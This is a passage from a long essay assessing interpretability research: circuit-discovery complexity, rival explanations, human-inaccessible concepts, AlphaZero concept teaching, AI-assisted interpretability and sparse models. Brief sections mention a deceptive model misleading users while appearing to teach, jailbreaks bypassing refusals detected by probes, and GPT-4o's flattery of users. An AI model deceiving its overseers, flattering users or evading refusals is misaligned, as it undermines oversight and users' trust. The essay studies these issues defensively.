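The inequality is therefore a good reason to stop hoping for a complete explanation of a large model that a person could absorb, but a much weaker reason to think that people cannot understand how the model works. Suzuki and Wang advise explaining the parts that matter for a given use, and designing AI governance on the premise that explanations are never completely faithful.

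The bound limits how short a complete explanation can be, even if an AI writes it. But an AI can select the relevant part. An applicant whom the bank refuses needs to know only which of the five rules applied. Similarly, an explainer that answers a specific question about a model's activations can leave out nearly everything else, but it first has to find the part that matters.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

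*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this search in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons. A set of neurons is a sufficient circuit for an input if it gives the same output as the full network when everything else is removed. One of the problems in the paper is to decide, given a network, an input and a number u, whether there is a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons.

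Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but finding one is harder. A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and under the usual assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is harder still, because even checking a candidate may require trying every input.

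Some easier problems are still useful to solve. One such problem is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential. A program can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. This takes at most as many steps as there are neurons. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing, and if the first neuron removed is essential, the circuit is the entire network. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which deletes components whose removal has little effect, finds roughly this kind of circuit, and that this explains why its results are sometimes interesting and often larger than necessary.

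People can also check whether a few suspected parts, such as duplicate clusters, serve as backups for each other. Ten parts have only 1,024 combinations, and a program can disable each combination in turn.

These are worst-case results. They show that some networks are very hard to analyse, but not whether trained networks are among them. Programs routinely solve large NP-complete problems in industry, and the single-input version of circuit finding can be translated into a form that such programs accept. Adolfi and colleagues allow that real networks may have structure that makes them easier to analyse, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers also seldom need the smallest circuit. When they do, an AI that can test more subsets than a human helps less than one might expect, because each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets to test.

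### Several explanations of one network

A search can also succeed too often. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the rule that governs a staircase light with two switches. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. There are several ways to work this out, including

(A or B) and not (A and B)

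(A and not B) or (B and not A)

If both switches are up, both formulas show that the light is off, but their intermediate steps differ. The step "A or B" in the top formula is true, while both bracketed steps in the bottom formula are false.

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing the neurons always had the effect on the output that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

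In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them down to one.

A language model is very different from a network that computes XOR, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in larger models, but they say someone would have to show why. One result gives some grounds for hope, because the number of explanations fell as they trained a network on more logic functions at once, up to about four. A network with one trivial task has spare neurons that allow many explanations, while a language model has far more to do with its neurons. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

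For some purposes, it does not matter which explanation is right. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with forces and positions or with energy and momentum, and they choose whichever makes the calculation easier. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network can also use whichever explanation is more convenient. But the choice matters to an auditor who needs to know the steps themselves. Suppose one explanation of a hiring model includes a step that detects the applicant's sex, and another passes the same tests without such a step. The auditor then does not know whether the model uses the applicant's sex, regardless of whether a person or an AI proposed the explanations.

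### Whether complex systems resist explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that looking for mechanisms is the wrong approach to large models, because complex systems in general are hard to explain mechanistically. When a system has a vast number of interacting parts, any accurate account of its mechanism may be too long for a person to grasp. They argued that AI researchers should instead start from large-scale patterns in a model's behaviour and representations, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following individual molecules.

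Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to a view of this kind, that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them become too complex to be useful. He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, which do not discourage biologists, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He is right that networks are easier to examine, since researchers can record every event in a network and then rerun it, which no biologist can do with a cell. His point about design is weaker, because people designed only the training process. Biologists also have many partial explanations of animals, such as how the heart pumps blood or how a nerve carries a signal, but have never produced a complete one. The comparison therefore supports the search for partial explanations much better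 than the search for a complete one.

Potts does not claim that current methods will succeed. He treats the sceptical position as a reason to look for better ones, and he concedes that he cannot point to a success story in AI safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. That case supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. But Potts also mentions that the discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, helped researchers design better models of another type without first having to understand the rest of the transformer.

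Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on the question. The doctor who would have stopped the pneumonia model needed to know only how it treated asthma. It is harder to show that a model will never do something, because the cause may lie in a part that the explanation leaves out. If the model that wrote insecure code in 2024 had come with an accurate account of how it wrote secure code in 2023, the user would still have been at risk. A partial explanation can rule out a behavior if it covers a part that controls everything after it. If the last step in the bank's program refuses all applicants under 18, an auditor who understands that step knows that no child will get a loan, whatever the earlier rules do. Language models usually run several mechanisms in parallel, so an auditor would first have to show that none of them bypasses such a step.

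## Concepts that people do not have

Even a short explanation is no use to a reader who lacks one of its concepts. A doctor could judge how the pneumonia model handled asthma because doctors already had the concept of asthma. If the model had relied instead on a pattern across forty blood measurements that nobody had noticed, an accurate report might have meant nothing to the doctor.

Three claims about such concepts are easy to confuse:

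1. Models use some concepts that people have not formed yet.
2. Models use some concepts that people could learn only with great effort.
3. Models use some concepts that no human could ever grasp.

People often lack concepts that they could learn quickly. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, where English has one. An English speaker could presumably learn the distinction from a few paint samples. Other concepts, such as quantum fields, take years of study, and most people never learn them. Neither example suggests that any concept is beyond all human minds.

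Two recent examples come from mathematics. Pierucci and colleagues recount that in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture linked to a problem of Paul Erdős about equal distances between points. Outside mathematicians then checked and analysed the argument, so people could follow it although none of them had found it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and this may turn out to be harder to follow. It came with a version that a computer can check line by line, and such a check can confirm a proof before anyone understands why it works. The Clay Mathematics Institute calls the problem "apparently settled" but has not finished its evaluation.

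It is easier to show by experiment that people can learn a concept than that they cannot. One person learning it is enough to show that it can be learned, but a failed lesson may only mean that the lesson was too short or badly designed. Anyone who thinks that people can never learn some concepts therefore needs an argument about the human mind.

### Are some concepts closed to human minds?

The philosopher Colin McGinn offered such an argument in 1989. He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

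1. A mind forms concepts by particular means, such as perception, introspection and inference from what these supply.
2. Those means leave some things out of reach. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and we can grasp things that a monkey cannot.
3. Human minds also evolved with particular means of forming concepts, and nothing guarantees that these reach everything.
4. So some real properties may be closed to every human.

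One objection to the first premise is that people keep adding to their means of forming concepts. Mathematics and microscopes have given us concepts that we would not have gained from perception and introspection alone. Hardly anyone disputes the premise about rats and monkeys, but Daniel Dennett denied that we can infer much about ourselves from it. A monkey that cannot understand electrons is not puzzled by them, because it cannot ask about them. People can use language to ask about almost anything, so perhaps we differ from monkeys more than monkeys differ from rats. Still, we might be able to ask a question without being able to understand the answer.

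The conclusion is only that some properties may be closed to us. McGinn went further and argued that the property of the brain that explains consciousness is closed to us. We observe experience only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, he argued, and no inference from either would lead us to the property that connects them. Critics replied that physicists regularly infer things that resemble nothing they have observed. Whether or not McGinn is right, someone arguing that a particular concept in a language model is closed to us would need to be as specific as he was, identifying the concept and explaining why each of our ways of forming concepts fails to reach it.

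The physicist David Deutsch defends the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he describes people as universal explainers. A large part of his case rests on the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with enough paper can carry out any computation that a universal computer can.
3. Understanding something is a physical process, and therefore a computation.
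4. So a person could in principle understand anything that any other mind can understand.

The first premise is a conjecture about physics that most physicists find plausible but nobody has proved. The premise about paper ignores time, since a person would die long before calculating a single token of even a small language model's output by hand. Some philosophers reject the third premise because they think understanding involves more than computation.

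Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not clearly follow. The clerk who applied the bank's rules in symbols carried out the whole computation without learning that it concerned money. A person who simulated an alien mind on paper might be in the same position, and any understanding might belong only to the simulated mind. Deutsch himself holds that people have a further ability to create explanations, which not every computer has. He also argues that believing in things we could never explain is no better than believing in magic. But a limit on human minds would be an ordinary fact of biology, and McGinn never supposed that the properties we cannot understand were supernatural.

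Deutsch accepts that another mind could be faster than ours and hold more in memory, and he expects people to make up the difference with machines. This matters for people without help from AI because, on his view, people could in principle understand a concept that takes 300 years to learn, but no unaided person will ever learn it.

### Olah's curve

Unfamiliar concepts may become more common as models surpass human ability, according to a conjecture by Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on circuits, that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported in 2019. Olah imagined plotting how easy models are to interpret against how capable they are. In his view, very simple models are easy to interpret because they contain little to understand. Somewhat better models are harder because they cannot yet represent the right concepts cleanly and use confused ones instead. Near human level, models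 become easier again as their concepts grow crisp and start to resemble ours. Beyond human level, they become harder as their concepts grow increasingly alien. Olah based the curve on intuition, not measurements.

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a good test of the last part of the curve because it plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, without human games or any reward for playing like a human. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its activations. A system can evidently pass human level at a task and still use many of our concepts. Language models train mostly on human writing, so they probably share even more of them.

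In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) roughly estimated how much AlphaZero represents that does not appear in human play. They ran 17,184 positions from human grandmasters' games through the network, did the same with positions from AlphaZero's games, and counted the independent dimensions that the activations filled. In one late layer, the human games filled 7,857 dimensions and AlphaZero's filled 8,269, about 5% more. In another, the human games filled 6,544 and AlphaZero's filled 6,771, about 3.5% more. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied as inputs, so the difference probably arises inside the network. But a dimension is not the same thing as a concept, and the count doesn't show whether people could learn what the extra dimensions represent.

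Pierucci and colleagues give a reason to distrust the repeated findings of familiar concepts. Many methods require a researcher to name a concept before looking for it, so they can only find concepts that people already have. Even methods that start without names are usually judged by whether people can label the results. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe, and suggest that we may have been looking in the wrong places.

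No one has yet tested Olah's curve directly on language models. The success rate that Lindsey and colleagues estimated comes mostly from one model, so it cannot show a trend. A proper test would apply the same method with the same effort to increasingly capable models. It would also have to separate the effect of unfamiliar concepts from the effect of size, because a larger model has more parts to study even if every concept in it is familiar. A model can also be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so human level is not a single point.

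### New words and unnamed concepts

If a model uses a concept that people lack, we can give it a name. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that we cannot understand AI with our existing vocabulary. They proposed coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that we want to teach to machines. They think a good new word is general enough to be useful in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise.

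As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represented those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can give people a precise way to ask a model for something. But the experiment did not test whether people can learn a machine's concept, because people already had the concepts of length and variety, and the model was the one learning the words. Hearing a name is not enough to learn a concept. For example, an English speaker who hears the Russian word for light blue still doesn't know which blues it covers.

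Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for concepts that researchers can find but cannot explain. In their account, to identify a representation, researchers have to locate it reliably, measure when it is active, and show that changing it has consistent effects. To interpret it, they have to say in human terms what it represents. Biologists have done something like identification with sperm whale calls, which have a known structure of rhythm and tempo, although much of their function is still unknown.

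The paper reports no experiment, and all its examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. In one, a feature makes it more likely that distant words share a particular letter. That would be an odd thing for a model to represent, but anyone could understand it once told. In another, Pierucci and colleagues imagine gradually shifting a model's activations from "love" towards "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem". There is always a point halfway between two lists of activations, but they accept that it matters only if the model uses it in some stable way. Whether any model does is unknown.

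They also give a mathematical argument. A property of a model's internal states can be treated as the set of states that have it. If there are N possible states, there are 2ᴺ such sets, and a real model has so many states that almost none of the sets has a usable description, just as most long strings can't be produced by a short program. If we idealise the activations as continuous, there are more sets than finite descriptions.

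That is correct, but it does not show that models use any of the indescribable sets. Almost every possible set of loan applicants also has no short description, yet the bank sorts its applicants with five rules. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding out which distinctions a trained model uses requires experiments.

Their proposed test also gives hardly any evidence that people could never form a concept. A candidate counts as a xeno-representation if it is stable and affects the model's behaviour, but every attempt to label it gives a weak or inconsistent result. Researchers would see the same thing if the concept were merely new, or if they had looked at the wrong examples. Passing the test would be some evidence that people have not formed the concept yet, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves hope for "eventual semantic understanding" in some cases.

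### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have, and then to teach these to people. They defined a concept as a unit of useful knowledge with the irrelevant parts removed, and assumed that the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations.

AlphaZero chooses a move with the help of a search that explores possible continuations. At a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v on which the preferred line scores higher than the worse lines at every step:

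minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t and j

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations t steps into the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is the list at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at step j. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, tends to give a direction that uses few neurons. A working version must also exclude v = 0, which trivially meets all the conditions.

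Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations (2, 1, 5) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) in a worse one. The direction (0, 0, 1) separates them, because the preferred line scores 5 and the other scores 1. The direction (0, −1, 0) also separates them, with scores of −1 and −3. Each further comparison rules out some candidates. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

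To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then kept only the concepts that could be taught. For each concept, they collected other positions that fitted the same direction, and chose as the student an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

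The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in human games, and again from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately than the human ones, no matter how many directions were used. This removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every thousand candidates would survive both filters.

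"Novel" here means poorly represented in a sample of human games, so a grandmaster might already know a "novel" idea and choose not to play it. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's lines of play, which may have given its directions an advantage in the comparison.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Schut and colleagues chose them because a concept just beyond human knowledge should be easiest for the strongest players to learn. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

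| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The published gain for grandmaster 4 is 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the score as 7 out of 16.

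One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally avoid. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

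Schut and colleagues find the concept hard to put into words and warn that their description may not capture it. Chess players already know its parts, and only the way AlphaZero combines them seems new. Pierucci and colleagues would call this ordinary novelty, like that of a mermaid, which combines things we already know. The grandmasters learned to predict moves, which is the most modest kind of understanding, but they may not have learned why the network groups these positions together.

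Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If they calculated it across the 13 concepts in the usual way, it could not be below about 0.32, given the average gain and the numbers of scores that rose, fell and stayed the same. The gain would still be more than twice 0.32.

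The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. All four grandmasters had the same kind of lesson, so we can't tell how much they would have improved after studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The experiment with the network student included this comparison. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think such experienced players are less prone to it. Chance could also explain part of the gain. The player who began with no correct answers could not do worse, and improved most, while the player with the best starting score improved least.

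*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists the study by Schut and colleagues among work with demonstrated practical value. That is generous for an experiment with four people, which Schut and colleagues describe only as a proof of concept. The experiment makes it plausible that a machine can have concepts that people have not formed but can learn. It provides no evidence of concepts that people cannot learn, and could hardly have done so, because the filters kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples.

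### A strategy that explanations failed to teach

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a better controlled experiment, in which the explanations did not help. Participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test, which is the one that divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, two and six provides 0.81, and one and seven provides 0.54. Participants scored 1 for choosing the best available test and 0 for choosing one that gave no information.

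A program learned the strategy from example circuits and expressed it as a set of logical rules. Language models translated the rules into English and summarised them. Other language models rated the resulting explanations, which scored higher than hand-written templates from earlier studies. The researchers then checked the top-rated quarter for each task themselves and found that some made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

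Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who were very slow. Of the rest, 40 learned by practice alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 also read short explanations by experts. Everyone saw visual feedback during practice. The test had 15 problems, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches for a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well for all three.

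The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Neither the experts' explanations nor the language models' had a significant effect, so the overall result doesn't show that language models explain worse than experts. The groups may also have been too small to detect a small benefit.

When the researchers looked only at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, they found that those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than both those who practised alone and those who read the language models' explanations, by about one standard deviation in each case. The language models' explanations gave no detectable advantage over practice. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it needs repeating. Ai and colleagues suspect that the language models' explanations were longer than the task justified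 and strained readers' working memory, whereas the experts stated the main rule briefly.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

| | Schut and colleagues | Ai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 4 world-class grandmasters | 144 people recruited online |
| What they learned | Concepts extracted from AlphaZero | A known strategy for choosing tests |
| Teaching material | Worked examples without words | Practice, with or without written explanations |
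| Comparison | Same people before and after | Three separate groups |
| Test | New puzzles on the same concepts | New problems, most of them in other settings |

The two studies' results are therefore compatible. Examples may teach better than text, and experts can get more from an example because they already know what to look for. The difference could equally come from the study designs. If Ai and colleagues had tested a single group before and after, they might have credited the explanations with what people learned from practice. If Schut and colleagues had included a second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, some or all of the gain might have disappeared.

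People already have the strategy that Ai and colleagues tried to teach. Anyone who plays twenty questions well uses it, so the failure cannot mean that humans are unable to learn it. If people one day fail to learn a concept from a language model, researchers will have to rule out the same ordinary causes, such as a wordy explanation or too little practice, before concluding that no human could learn it.

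## The argument for using AI, and the alternatives to it

Researchers who use AI to interpret AI usually start from a shortage of labour. There are far more features, circuits and models than people to study them, and they expect the gap to widen. Written out, their argument is:

1. The amount that needs explaining grows faster than the number of people who can explain it.
2. The supply of AI labour grows with computing power.
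3. Present AI systems can already do useful parts of the analysis.
4. People can check enough of what those systems produce.
5. So AI assistance lets people understand more about advanced models than they could unaided.

### How well the premises hold up

The number of analysts has risen fast. In an interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, the host from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, estimated that the field had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. The number of parts under study grew by roughly the same factor, from the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to the 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used in their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. So far, then, the number of parts per analyst has hardly grown. But the field can't easily grow a hundredfold again, and connections multiply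 faster than parts, so a hundred times as many features means ten thousand times as many pairs. Each new model also needs a new set of labels.

The number of parts in a model may not matter for a specific question. An explanation of how a model takes asthma into account, for example, may be just as short for a model ten times the size. The number matters more when people are looking for faults that nobody has thought of, because they cannot know in advance which parts to examine.

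The support for the second premise is mostly arithmetic. If a language model takes ten seconds to label a feature, a thousand copies can label 30 million in three and a half days, and more computers would shorten that further. The difficulty is the work that stays with people. If s is the share of the original work that people must still do, and AI does the rest N times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

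1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out how much extra processors will help. With s = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the factor is 91, and no amount of computing power can raise it above 100. People who recheck one label in a hundred, at ten minutes each, would still need 25 working years. A thousand copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent analysts.

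The best evidence for the third premise comes from narrow jobs in which a language model proposes a description and an ordinary program tests it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a model suggest up to 100 descriptions for each weight they studied, which no human team would do. AI systems are less reliable when they run a whole study. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes a system called The AI Scientist, which submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop. The workshop accepted one of them, and about 70% of submissions overall. The system often implemented its own ideas incorrectly and made up citations. Later systems may well do better, and these failures don't refute the premise, which claims only that AI can do useful parts of the analysis.

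The remaining issues are whether people can check enough of the result, which is the premise the argument depends on most, and what "understand" means in the conclusion. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) warns of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". A database of 30 million accurate labels would fit that description if nobody learned anything from it.

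### From judging answers to reading internals

In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposed that AI systems should help people evaluate other AI systems. At the time, researchers were learning to train an AI on human judgements of its work, which fails when the work is too hard for people to judge. If an AI is being trained to write novels, for example, reading every draft would take too long, so people first train simpler AI helpers, perhaps one to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. They use these helpers to judge the drafts, and the system they train this way can later help them judge something harder. The proposal assumes that judging work is usually easier than producing it.

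Leike's helpers examined what a system produced. In July 2023, OpenAI extended the idea to what happens inside a model when it announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a vast amount of computing power. One of its jobs would be to search a model's internals for signs of trouble, which is called automated interpretability. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

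The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. He then joined Anthropic to work on similar problems. The episode is little evidence of whether the plan was technically sound, but it qualifies the second premise, because more computing power provides more AI labour for interpretability only if a company chooses to use it that way.

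### A model that teaches its user

Most AI assistance ends in a written explanation that is the same for every reader. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, instead propose a conversation in which a large language model (LLM) teaches the user about itself. They call a method agentic if it has three properties. The model takes the initiative, for instance by offering an unrequested clarification. The exchange runs over several turns. The model also builds up a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user understand the model better.

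One of their examples, all hypothetical, builds on the AlphaZero study. A chess tutor built on a language model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a new concept under an invented name, set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and answer questions. The grandmasters in the real study had no one to ask, and the readers in Ai and colleagues' experiment could not tell the language model that its explanation was too long.

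Kim and colleagues contrast their conversational approach with "inspective" methods, such as finding circuits, which examine the model's internals and aim to be exhaustive. A conversation covers only what the user and the model happen to discuss, so it can miss important behaviour. The approach is also hard to evaluate in controlled comparisons, because the user's replies are part of the method and two users will take the conversation in different directions. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for some of the users, and asking the tutor to end with a written summary that other people can criticise.

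The approach also relies on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could mislead its user while appearing to teach, and its picture of the user's knowledge would presumably help it do so. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to use that period to catch up. They suggest that researchers talk to a suspect model while changing its activations, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers can see. Nobody knows yet how well this would work.

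### Reservations about the goal

In his 2023 essay *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah accepted that automation might be one way to study very large models. He was not keen on it, partly because he preferred humans to do the understanding and partly because he was uneasy about trusting AI to audit AI for safety. He hoped that networks would turn out to have large-scale structure, much as a body has organs, so that people could start from a manageable overview and look at the details only where necessary.

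Nanda once hoped for something close to full understanding of models, encouraged by results like his own on clock arithmetic. He told 80,000 Hours that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well". He thinks models are too messy for anyone to understand one well enough to guarantee that the remaining part contains no deception. He doubts that any other method could guarantee this either, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you. He now wants researchers to use interpretability to answer the most important questions as well as they can, and thinks it is very likely to be moderately valuable.

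Nanda has also become "a big convert" to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise one property from a model's activations. His team used probes to detect harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing, but its activations still represented the request as harmful, and a probe could detect this. A probe needs so little compute that it can run on every conversation, and people can use it without an AI-written explanation, but it reveals very little about how the model works. Nanda's position therefore somewhat weakens the case for AI assistance, because a simple trained tool may be enough to answer some of the most useful questions.

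Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL are more worried about the pace of change. In a June 2026 *Science* editorial, they warned that AI has begun to develop faster than people's understanding of it. A Chinese news report, *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (刘, 2026), summarises their reasons. AI systems increasingly help to design other AI systems, and they communicate with one another in ways that may drift from human language. They are also learning about people faster than people are learning about them. An editorial is not evidence that these trends will continue. But if Horvitz and West are right, developers may do better to train models that are easier to understand than to try to explain models after training.

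### Models trained to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept across many neurons.

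Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and for each task removed as much of the model as they could without losing performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. The model still did the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits at its average value, but did them badly when they removed only the circuits.

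Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is the kind of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues ask for, and people reached it without an AI to explain the circuit to them.

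Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, though, and Gao and colleagues studied circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. They say sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small networks translating between the two, but call the results preliminary.

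How much of such a model can people read, beyond a few chosen circuits? Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took individual nonzero weights and asked a language model to describe the passages in which each one matters. In one model, trained on simple stories, they found a weight that matters around words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a description, a program switches the weight on only where the description applies:

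recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

L₀ is the intact model's prediction error, L_off is the error with the weight switched off everywhere, and L_f is the error with the weight on only where the description applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, the description recovers 80% of the weight's effect. The program then runs a second test with the weight on only where the description does not apply. A description passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect in the first test, at most 25% is recovered in the second, and it applies to no more than half of the text.

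| Model | Share of sampled nonzero weights with a description that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31%, but the stricter figures are the better guide. Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed, but most of the surviving weights have no short description that passes. Even a description that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it does. Each part of a sparse model is easier to read, but there are still tens of thousands of parts, and the researchers needed a language model to read them.

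*Steerling-8B*, from the company Guide Labs, is much larger, with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they inserted a layer of named concepts just before the model's output. An ordinary transformer gives each possible token y a score by multiplying its final list of activations h by a list of weights W_y. In Steerling, h is a sum of a part k from known concepts, a part u from concepts that the model learned without names, and a remainder r, so the score splits exactly:

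W_y · h = W_y · k + W_y · u + W_y · r

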